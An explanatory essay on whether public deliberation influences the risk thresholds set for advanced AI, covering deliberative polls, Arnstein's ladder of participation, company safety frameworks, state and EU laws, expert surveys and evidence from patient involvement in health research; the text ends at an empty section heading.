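# Whether public deliberation shapes the risk tolerances set for AI systems

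## What it means for the public to shape a risk threshold

Each time a company releases an advanced AI system, it accepts some chance of harm on behalf of everyone the harm could reach. A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which a company or regulator treats a risk as unacceptable or requires more safeguards. So far, companies, regulators and their expert advisers have set most of the thresholds for AI. Public deliberation, in which ordinary people learn about a question and discuss it before giving their views, is one way to bring other people's judgement into the decision. Organisers have used it on subjects from crime to city transport. Whether it changes the risks that AI developers take is harder to establish, partly because "shaping" a threshold can mean several things.

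### One release decision, two kinds of question

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company deciding whether to release a language model that is very useful to biologists and slightly useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. By releasing it, the company could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. No one can judge that figure without knowing whether the increase is absolute or relative. An absolute increase of 0.01% is one extra chance in ten thousand, while a relative increase of 0.01% on a baseline of, say, 0.3% is about three in ten million. The paper recommends absolute figures, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

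The size of the risk is a factual question, though a hard one. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The increase means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models only attacks by lone individuals and estimates a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. All these estimates depend heavily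 on expert judgement, and experts can be wrong about the present as well as the future. Most of those in the first study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

More virology research can't settle whether 1,200 expected deaths a year is too many. That depends on what people get in return and what they think they owe to those who might die. Koessler and colleagues divide this value question into three trade-offs: harms against benefits, the cost of reducing the risk, and how cautious to be when all the estimates are uncertain. Safeguards illustrate the second. In another of the study's scenarios, where AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza, the median expert estimated the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if companies blocked attempts to trick their models and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and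 customers. Someone still has to decide whether the screening is worth its cost and whether to accept the remaining risk.

The two questions are not fully separate. Anyone who accepts or rejects a scientific claim on incomplete evidence may be mistaken, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains why the practical stakes affect which mistake is worse. If an aircraft engine may have a defect, it is better to delay the flight unnecessarily than to fly with a bad engine. An evaluator with inconclusive results about a model's usefulness to attackers must also decide which mistake to risk. Values also affect which harms an estimate includes. If a company counts only harm within twelve months of release, its estimate excludes a weapons project that takes several years.

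People's opinions about AI risk depend partly on how large they think the risk is. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The general public's figure was 35%. A person who favors releasing an AI system may therefore be willing to bear more risk than the experts, or may believe the risk is smaller. An exercise to measure how much risk people will accept has to give them an estimate to respond to and check that they have understood it.

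### Tolerance, threshold, capability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists at least five technical meanings of "risk". Here it means the probability and severity of harm taken together. Many analysts multiply the two to get an expected loss, which is convenient but discards information. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected loss as the certain death of one person, but people may reasonably treat them differently.

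A *risk tolerance* is the level of risk that a person, organisation or society is willing to accept for a given benefit. A *risk threshold* turns that tolerance into a rule. For example, US aviation guidance says that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Some official documents also call this kind of rule a "risk tolerance". A *capability threshold* is a specified level of AI ability, such as being able to give a novice working instructions for a pathogen. It is used in place of a risk threshold because developers can test abilities more easily than they can estimate harm. The substitute is imperfect because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves, which is why *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities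 sources of risk rather than risks.

AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which leave the level of risk they tolerate largely unstated. Koessler and colleagues propose starting with a risk threshold, then modelling how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and finding the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Public judgement most obviously belongs in the first step, but later steps can undo its effect. For example, a panel might ask for a risk limit ten times stricter, and the company might then adopt a more optimistic model of how attackers behave and leave its capability threshold unchanged.

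### Ways of taking part

Health research has long brought outsiders into expert decisions, a practice called *patient and public involvement*. *Reviewing progress in public involvement in NIHR research* (Staniszewska, Denegri and colleagues, 2018) defines involvement, for England's National Institute for Health Research, as research done "with" or "by" patients or members of the public. They may help choose the research question, decide which outcomes to measure or interpret the data. People who only take the trial drug or attend a talk about the findings are not involved in this sense. By the same reasoning, users whose conversations an AI company analyses have not taken part in setting its thresholds.

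A *citizens' panel* is a group of people, selected by lot and balanced to resemble a population, who learn about and discuss a public question. If the panel meets over several sessions and agrees on written recommendations, it is a *citizens' assembly*. A *deliberative poll* measures what each participant thinks before and after the discussion, and participants don't have to agree. James Fishkin of Stanford University devised the method in 1988, and the first poll took place in Manchester in April 1994. According to Participedia, 301 people spent two days discussing crime policy.

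The organisers give a questionnaire to a random sample of the population, then invite everyone in the sample to an event, usually over a weekend. They can use the answers to check whether the people who attend hold different opinions from those who decline. Before the event, participants receive briefing materials that set out the arguments for and against each proposal. The organisers also publish these materials so that outsiders can check their balance. At the event, the organisers randomly assign participants to small groups with trained moderators. Each group discusses the issue and agrees on questions, which competing experts and politicians answer in front of everyone. At the end, participants answer the original questions again. Some polls add another questionnaire on arrival, as Fishkin and Luskin explained before a Europe-wide event.

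Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* presents the changes in opinion as the conclusions the whole public would reach if it had the chance to become informed. That is a strong inference, and the best way to test part of it is with a control group, a second random sample that answers both questionnaires without deliberating. Stanford's outline of the method does not include one. In a South Korean poll of August 2011, the share of participants who wanted their country to have nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Those figures alone don't show how much of the 19-point fall came from the discussions rather than from the news or from answering the same question twice. If support in a control group had fallen by 4 points over the same period, deliberation would account for about 15 of the 19 points.

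### Arnstein's ladder and tokenism

A well-run poll may still have no effect on decisions. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the classic account of this problem. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, ranked eight forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. She called the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation because officials use them to win support or to correct people's attitudes. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, "tokenism" because citizens can hear, speak and, under placation, advise, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three are partnership, where citizens negotiate with officials, and delegated power and citizen control, where they hold most of the seats or run the programme.

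Arnstein's examples are more instructive than her scheme. In Providence, Rhode Island, a neighbourhood was half black and half white, and black residents objected that a plan for six small playgrounds put four in the white part. An official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most of the residents evidently did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan. A meeting about AI evaluations could go the same way. Elsewhere, repeated surveys found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds above all. Arnstein pointed out that they had not been told of the alternatives, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A panel is in a similar position if it may choose between three release thresholds but may not choose to delay the release.

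One of Arnstein's cases doesn't fit her ladder well, though. Planners in Denver wanted to teach residents to be better consumers because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their pay cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. This was consultation, the fourth rung, and it changed the plan. Arnstein allowed that real programmes might need 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. But neither caveat addresses the Denver case, because the ladder ranks power, and people without power sometimes influence decisions. It therefore makes sense to reserve *tokenism* for involvement that has no real chance of changing a decision. This is narrower than Arnstein's usage, which covers every purely advisory body.

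### Three tests

Three separate tests follow from this.

- **Opinion:** did taking part change what people think, compared with similar people who did not take part?
- **Influence:** did the decision differ from the one that the decision-maker would have reached anyway? A traceable change of this kind is called *uptake*.
- **Authority:** did the participants have the right to decide, alone or jointly, or could they only advise?

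Deliberation can change people's opinions about a risk without giving them influence over the threshold or authority to set it. Suppose a company invites 300 people to a deliberative poll about a model that would speed up drug research. It asks whether they would accept, in return, one extra chance in ten thousand each year of an attack that kills at least a thousand people. Support rises from 40% before the weekend to 65% afterwards, but only from 40% to 43% in a control group, so deliberation accounts for about 22 points of the increase. A month later the company announces a threshold of one in ten thousand, which matches the participants' majority view, and thanks the public for its guidance. However, its board had approved that number before the invitations went out and would have published it whatever the poll found, so the participants had no influence over it. They also had no authority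 to set it, because the company had kept the right to ignore the result.

If most participants had instead rejected the risk as too high and the company had then tightened its limit, they would probably have had influence without authority, although a letter from a regulator that same week could also explain the change. If the company had signed a binding promise to adopt the participants' number, and they had picked the one the board already favoured, they would have had authority but changed nothing. Participants whose views stay the same throughout the deliberation can still influence a company that had misjudged those views.

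Real cases rarely come with a dated board decision, so researchers often compare the panel's text with the policy that followed. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, tested that method on a panel of 40 Brussels residents who met for four days in 2017 and produced 74 ideas for the region's ten-year transport plan. The final plan matched 55 of them (74%), but Vrydagh found that 44 of the 74 already fitted what the governing coalition and the transport minister's party had said they wanted three years earlier. The first version of the plan fully adopted 25 of those 44 ideas and only 7 of the 30 new ones. Even those seven may overstate the panel's influence, since the officials who drafted the plan had never published their own preferences, and those whom Vrydagh interviewed could not recall learning anything new from the panel.

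The interviews also revealed an effect that comparing the texts would have missed. The plan took a position against cars, and the press had been attacking the transport administration. Officials used the panel's report as evidence that ordinary people supported them, which helped the plan get through negotiations between ministers. Comparing texts can also miss the panel's influence on a measure that differs from its request. The panel asked for a road toll that only non-residents would pay. Officials told Vrydagh that European law prohibited this and that residents' short car trips were part of the problem, so they turned the idea into a charge per kilometre for every driver. Vrydagh could not rule out that the legal and political reasons were a pretext, but if the officials were telling the truth, the panel had influenced the charge.

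## How AI risk thresholds are set today, and who is consulted

On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to decide in advance how much risk from their systems would be too much. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed, under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to give thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how the company had chosen those thresholds. The companies also promised not to develop or release a system if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

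The companies kept the right to choose their own thresholds, which they could define by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. They agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters, "as appropriate". Other governments, such as those of Kenya and Indonesia, are consulted only if a company chooses to ask them.

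Only the last of the eight commitments mentions the public. In it, the companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public help to assess the risks and judge whether the framework is adequate. A company could therefore comply by saying that it involved no outsiders. In the UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. The public would then be judging thresholds that companies had already chosen.

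By the end of the summit, 27 countries had also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for advanced AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Some companies acted first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, found that twelve companies had published a framework and that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had made the Seoul promise but not published one.

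### The thresholds in company frameworks

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 lists four thresholds for AI systems. A model crosses one of them if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another concerns new kinds of weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy also covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

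The remaining threshold concerns AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means that two years' progress happens in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

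None of the four thresholds includes a probability. Anthropic states what a model would have to be able to do, but not how likely a pandemic would have to become before the company refused to release the model. It makes that judgement case by case, in a risk report every three to six months, where it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A citizens' panel could help to answer this value question, but Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They decide after staff experts have drafted the report and colleagues have criticised it, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company from outside the board.

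Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts for feedback on a draft. It must also commission a public review if a report covers models that cross the research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have experience of testing AI for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company. They can object to the company's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but they can't block a release. Anthropic's policy has no step for asking members of the public how much risk they would accept.

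OpenAI's 2025 framework came closer to a numerical threshold. As Stelling and colleagues report, it counted harm as severe if thousands of people died or were gravely injured, or if the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not specify what probability of such harm it would accept. For AI research, it set a threshold at a model that could deliver one model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used "critical capability levels", which it linked to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either the risk or the harm. For AI systems that might pursue goals their developers never intended, Google DeepMind called its levels exploratory and declined to set criteria for acceptable risk.

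Companies also set different thresholds for how much harm is serious enough to count. xAI set its misuse threshold at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's figures are at least ten times higher for deaths and a hundred times higher for damage. These differences might be defensible, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that documented how it had chosen its risk tolerance or expressed it as a probability combined with a severity.

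### Using a risk threshold directly or indirectly

Companies have a respectable reason for relying on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, concedes that risk thresholds measure what people care about. But its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says companies find them hard to apply reliably because future risks are so complex and uncertain. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept this difficulty but do not conclude that companies should do without risk thresholds. They distinguish between using a risk threshold directly, to decide whether to release a model, and indirectly, to decide where to set capability thresholds.

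A risk threshold might limit the added risk of an attack that kills at least a thousand people to one in ten thousand per year. A company can apply this limit directly by estimating how much a model would add to the risk and comparing the estimate with the limit. It can also apply the limit indirectly by working out beforehand which abilities would push the risk past it. For example, if 50 people a year attempt such an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the yearly risk is about 0.5 in ten thousand. A model that tripled their chances would raise it to 1.5 in ten thousand, an increase equal to the limit. The company would look for a test that shows when a model can help a novice that much, and would use a certain score on that test as its capability threshold.

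With the indirect method, the company doesn't have to make a new risk estimate for every release, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 25 people a year attempted the attack, the same limit would permit a model that made each attempt five times as likely to succeed. A company that adopted a public panel's limit would therefore also have to publish its risk model for outsiders to tell whether the limit affected the capability threshold.

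Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would base most decisions on capability thresholds derived from risk thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately define the risk thresholds. The company frameworks don't state a risk threshold, so readers can't check whether the capability thresholds in them are derived from one.

### Choosing the baseline and changing the threshold

Any limit on added risk also needs a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two. A company can compare its model with the level of risk at a fixed date in the past, or it can count only the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the risk from everything already available. The choice matters when companies release models one after another. Suppose ten models each add 0.9 in ten thousand to the yearly risk. All ten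 would pass a marginal limit of one in ten thousand, even though they add nine in ten thousand together. If the same limit were measured from a fixed baseline, the second model would fail, because the first two together add 1.8 in ten thousand.

Anthropic moved towards the marginal view in February 2026. It had previously promised to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That could well be true, but every company can make the same argument, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic has added some protection by requiring the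 board and the trust to approve the risk report when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. In those cases, the company must also acknowledge any significant absolute risk.

The choice of baseline is a question for public deliberation, because people who would accept one company's small addition to risk might reject the total if they saw it. An organiser who gave a panel only the marginal figure would be making an important choice for the panel.

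The companies can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but a company could drop a public panel's threshold within months unless it had also agreed on who may change it.

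Companies also have discretion in deciding whether a model, or the company itself, has reached a threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the documentation concerns a single model. Anthropic's policy lets it count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. This discretion led to an earlier warning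 here, but a less cautious company could use it to delay one.

### Legal requirements

The law so far adds little about how much risk is acceptable. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. The code requires them to state and justify the level of systemic risk they will accept, but they propose that level themselves.

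California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it does not specify what probability of such an incident is acceptable. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. The two state laws and the EU code do not require companies to ask the public what level of risk to accept.

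This approach may discourage companies from stating their risk tolerance. If the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a precise limit creates more legal exposure than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation in California remains unclear. A regulator that wanted public judgement to matter would probably have to set the limit itself, or at least require every company to state a numerical limit.

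### Scores for consultation

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators use numerical limits. One criterion is whether developers "engage in public consultations or seek guidance from regulators where available" when setting their risk tolerance. To get full marks, a company must have a structured process for seeking public input and specify when it must consult regulators.

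Google DeepMind scored 10%, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI all scored 0%. The criterion covers both the public and regulators, so a company that had promised to consult only its regulator should have scored above 0%. The assessors gave DeepMind its 10% for references to "relevant high-quality research" and to information from industry forums, which had nothing to do with the public.

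The consultation criterion counts for about 0.9% of the total score. It makes up half of the mark for the process of defining a risk tolerance, which is 20% of the mark for risk tolerance, which is 35% of the mark for risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total. A company could score zero for consultation and still reach 99% overall, so the lack of consultation explains almost none of the low totals, which ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The assessors chose the weights based on their view of what makes risk management effective. Someone who thought that the people at risk should help set the limit would have given consultation much more weight.

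The assessors looked only at the frameworks, so they would have missed any public consultation on risk that a company had not written into its framework. A written promise to consult would not prove that anyone had listened to the public. The assessors used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced, but the July 2026 version does not provide for public consultation on risk tolerance either.

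### What experts think about who should decide

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts most strongly rejected the statement that companies alone should set thresholds. The researchers invited 379 people, mostly from a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 166 took part in September and October 2024.

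| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |

Conflicts of interest help to explain the result. The experts' mean agreement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set was 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. They were nearly as worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). About a fifth of those who gave their sector worked for private firms. These respondents were roughly neutral (-0.08) on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, while the others tended to agree (0.70).

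The 1.08 for "stakeholder panels" can't count as support for citizens' panels, because the survey had no question about citizens' panels. The survey defined stakeholder panels as bodies made up of governments, AI companies, academics, civil society groups, affected people and others with an interest in the outcome. Their members represent organisations or causes, whereas most people on a citizens' panel represent only themselves.

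Asked who should provide input, the experts rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and the general public (0.66). The experts thus favoured consulting the public, but rated it below the other five groups, including the AI companies whose conflicts of interest worried them so much. Some argued that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to give useful input. This is a serious objection to asking lay people how likely an AI-assisted attack is, but a weaker objection to asking them whether a given probability of attack is worth accepting for a given benefit. The survey did not separate these two questions, so it is unclear whether the experts would rate the public higher on the second.

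Schuett and colleagues asked experts how to justify a risk threshold. The experts gave mild support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (-0.02) about thresholds based on "revealed preferences", the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. These ratings also do not show what the experts thought of public deliberation, which they did not rate. Deliberation would mean asking people what risk from AI they would accept after, for example, two days of briefings and discussion. Revealed preferences are inferred from behavior instead, and a person who drives to work may have no other way to get there, may not know the odds of a crash, and has at least some control over the car.

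Alongside the survey, the researchers ran an open consultation on the OECD's AI policy website from July to October 2024. They promoted it by email and on LinkedIn, and it drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also answered the expert survey. The participants were volunteers, and many evidently knew the field well. When asked for useful publications, they recommended 79 resources, including 37 academic papers, and eleven people named Koessler and colleagues' work on risk thresholds. None of the six questions was about how much risk is acceptable. The consultation gathered useful comments, including eight calls for public consultation, but it can't show what the wider public thinks.

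### Calls to slow down

In the fall of 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for limits on the pace of AI development as a whole. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates and develops the plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety. Amodei also proposes a law with "speed limits" to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Governments and companies would thus define the limits together. When asked about thresholds, the surveyed experts had been neutral on this arrangement.

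Amodei rejects a complete halt because he considers it infeasible, believes authoritarian states must not build AI first and expects large benefits from the technology. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The company took a narrower step on 30 November, when it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that a company can hold back products without a law requiring it. Legislation would give voters some influence over later decisions like this through the governments they elect. People in countries that took no part would have no such influence, even though the same AI systems could harm them.

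## What patient and public involvement has changed in health research

AI companies have rarely consulted the public about risk thresholds, so evidence on whether consultation would change them has to come from other fields. Health research is a good source because its experts make technical decisions on behalf of patients, and some have run trials to test what happens when patients help make those decisions.

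Involvement is common but far from universal. Journals in the *BMJ* family require authors to state whether they involved patients or the public, and about 40% of these statements report that they did, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols. *Evaluating Process and Outcomes of Public Involvement* (Wearn, Brennan‐Tovey and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth of involvement in British applied research as exponential. For *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, Snape, Kirkham and colleagues (2014) surveyed researchers, funders, research managers and members of the public. Of the 301 who answered, 88% agreed that involvement can make a major difference to how research findings change services. But Snape and colleagues add that published accounts often fail to explain precisely what difference it made.

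The review *Mapping the impact of patient and public involvement* (Brett, Staniszewska and colleagues, 2014) searched the literature from 1995 to 2009 and found 66 studies. According to *Public involvement in health and social sciences research*, these studies reported benefits at every stage of research, though some also reported extra time and cost. A second review, *Patient engagement in research* (Domecq, Prutsky and colleagues, 2014), found 142 studies, of which 103 were qualitative and seven were randomised trials. Only 43 of the 142 reported what involvement had achieved.

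Even a randomised trial cited as evidence for involvement may not have tested its effect. Domecq and colleagues cite a trial of osteopathy for children with cerebral palsy as showing that parents' help with the design raised enrolment and retention. But the trial compared children who received osteopathy with children who received only standard therapy, so it tested the treatment. To test the parents' contribution, the researchers would have needed a second version of the study that parents had not helped to design.

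Much of the remaining evidence consists of researchers' own accounts. Dudley and colleagues interviewed researchers who ran clinical trials, and over half thought that involvement had influenced the trial or how they thought about it. *A Systematic Review on Patient and Public Involvement in Research* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 studies of children with speech, language or hearing difficulties. In all eight studies that evaluated the effects of involvement, the researchers did the evaluation. Researchers are well placed to know what they would have done without involvement, but they also have a reason to judge it favourably, since funders such as England's National Institute for Health Research expect involvement in the work they pay for.

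### Changes at each stage of research

Patients raise questions that researchers have missed. Domecq and colleagues report that when researchers in the Netherlands asked a random sample of people with asthma or chronic lung disease what to study, the patients chose some topics outside the existing Dutch research programmes. There is much less evidence on whether such suggestions change what gets funded. Wiles, Kay and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services*, searched for randomised trials up to February 2020 and found 23, none of which tested involvement in setting a research agenda or choosing methods. None of the 21 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed reported a role for patients or families in commissioning, which includes reviewing proposals and applying for grants.

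Involving patients early also sometimes leads researchers to abandon the whole idea of a trial, as Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018) note in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*. This is a much bigger change than improving a leaflet, but studies of enrolment can't detect it because a trial that never starts has no enrolment rate.

Involving patients and the public at the design stage can change what researchers measure. Yang and colleagues describe a study of a virtual reality game for children with cochlear implants, in which the researchers adopted outcome measures that parents had suggested. A 2018 trial by Armstrong and colleagues, which Wiles and colleagues review, compared two groups, with 18 people between them, that drafted questions for a medical guideline on using a type of brain scan to diagnose dementia. Only one group included advocates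 for patients and carers. The groups' lists of questions, benefits and harms were largely similar, but the group with advocates asked how quickly a person's condition would get worse, while the other asked only whether dementia would develop.

Because there was only one group of each kind, the difference may reflect the individuals in them. Still, this kind of change is directly relevant to risk thresholds, which must define a harm in order to limit it. For instance, a panel might care whether the damage from an AI system is reversible, while the company defines harm only by deaths and financial losses. Little other research covers guidelines, and *Protocol: Assessing the impact of interest-holder engagement on guideline development* reports no earlier review of how involvement affects them.

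Patients more often help with documents. *Consumer involvement in the development of healthcare policy and research*, a Cochrane review last updated in 2009, covers six randomised trials with 2,123 participants. Two of the trials provided moderate-quality evidence that patients' input makes information material more relevant, readable and understandable. One gave leaflets to 235 people having an endoscopy, and the other to 100 surgical patients who would control their own pain relief. Wiles and colleagues later called the evidence from these trials equivocal because the results differed by outcome. For example, the surgical patients found the material clearer and learned more from it, but worried just as much about using the pain relief.

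A clearer document may not help people understand what they are agreeing to. In a trial with 1,092 Gulf War veterans, a focus group of veterans revised the consent document for a study of treatments for their illnesses. Those who received the revised version understood the study no better than those who received the researchers' original. So even if lay people commented on the briefing materials for a panel on AI, the organizers would still need to check that participants understood the materials.

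Patients have also collected data. In two trials, with 120 and 530 users of mental health services, either former patients or staff asked people how satisfied they were with their care. People reported slightly lower satisfaction to former patients than to staff, by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when reviewers pooled the results. In the smaller trial, they also gave extremely negative answers more often to former patients. The effect is small, but any company that asks people about its own risks may likewise get less favourable answers if it uses independent interviewers instead of its own staff.

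Evidence on the later stages is thinner. Studies collected by Brett and colleagues reported that involvement led researchers to take more account of patients' concerns when interpreting data, and that the results were used more widely. Domecq and colleagues describe a study in Yakima Valley, Washington, in which 13 community members and others with a stake in the work met throughout the project. Hispanic farm workers and their families took part in every stage, including the analysis, and presented the results alongside the researchers at town hall meetings. Nobody ran the same study without them, so their effect on the conclusions is unknown. Only five of Yang and colleagues' 21 studies reported involvement in publicising results, and only two reported involvement in putting them into practice.

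### Enrolment and retention in clinical trials

The best quantitative evidence concerns recruitment. Crocker and colleagues found 26 studies that compared enrolment or retention with and without patient and public involvement. For their main estimate, they combined the seven randomised studies of enrolment. In these, patients or lay people helped design or deliver information for potential participants, such as leaflets and videos. In one study, churches also hosted recruitment sessions.

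Patient and public involvement multiplied the odds of enrolling by 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 100 of every 1,000 patients would normally enrol, involvement would add about 14, with a confidence interval from 1 to 30.

The true effect could be smaller. Only one of the seven studies tested patients' input alone, while the others combined it with contributions from designers, researchers or other professionals. Wiles and colleagues also include a 2016 trial by Hughes-Morley and colleagues that is missing from the meta-analysis. That trial covered 8,182 patients and found that involvement made no difference to recruitment for a mental health trial. The interval of the pooled estimate only just excludes no effect, so adding a null result of that size might have made the estimate statistically insignificant.

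When Crocker and colleagues added 12 non-randomised studies, the odds ratio rose to 1.87 (1.25 to 2.80), but they judged all 12 to be at serious or critical risk of bias. The results also vary widely. In Arizona, partners from Catholic churches suggested and helped to run a recruitment campaign among Mexican Americans at risk of diabetes, and the odds of enrolling were 13 times higher than with the researchers' own methods. In Michigan, churches and other religious organisations tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes, and the odds of enrolling were 59% lower than when the health system recruited them. The Michigan researchers suggested that people may not have wanted their congregation to know about their illness.

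Who takes part may also matter. Across all the studies, the odds ratio was 3.14 when at least one person involved had lived with the condition as a patient or carer, and 1.07 when none had. This comparison is exploratory and the two sets of studies differ in other ways, so at best it justifies a proper test. For retention, the three randomised studies gave an odds ratio of 1.16 (interval 0.33 to 4.14), which is compatible with a large improvement or a large decline.

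We can learn little from this about setting a risk threshold. Researchers want people to enrol, and a patient who makes an information sheet more persuasive is helping to carry out someone else's decision. Crocker and colleagues themselves warn that patients might feel pressured to enrol, and ask whether the patients who advise on a trial have the skills to judge its risks on behalf of others. An AI company could likewise use public input to make its safety policy easier to accept without changing how much risk it takes.

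### A trial of decisions made with and without patients

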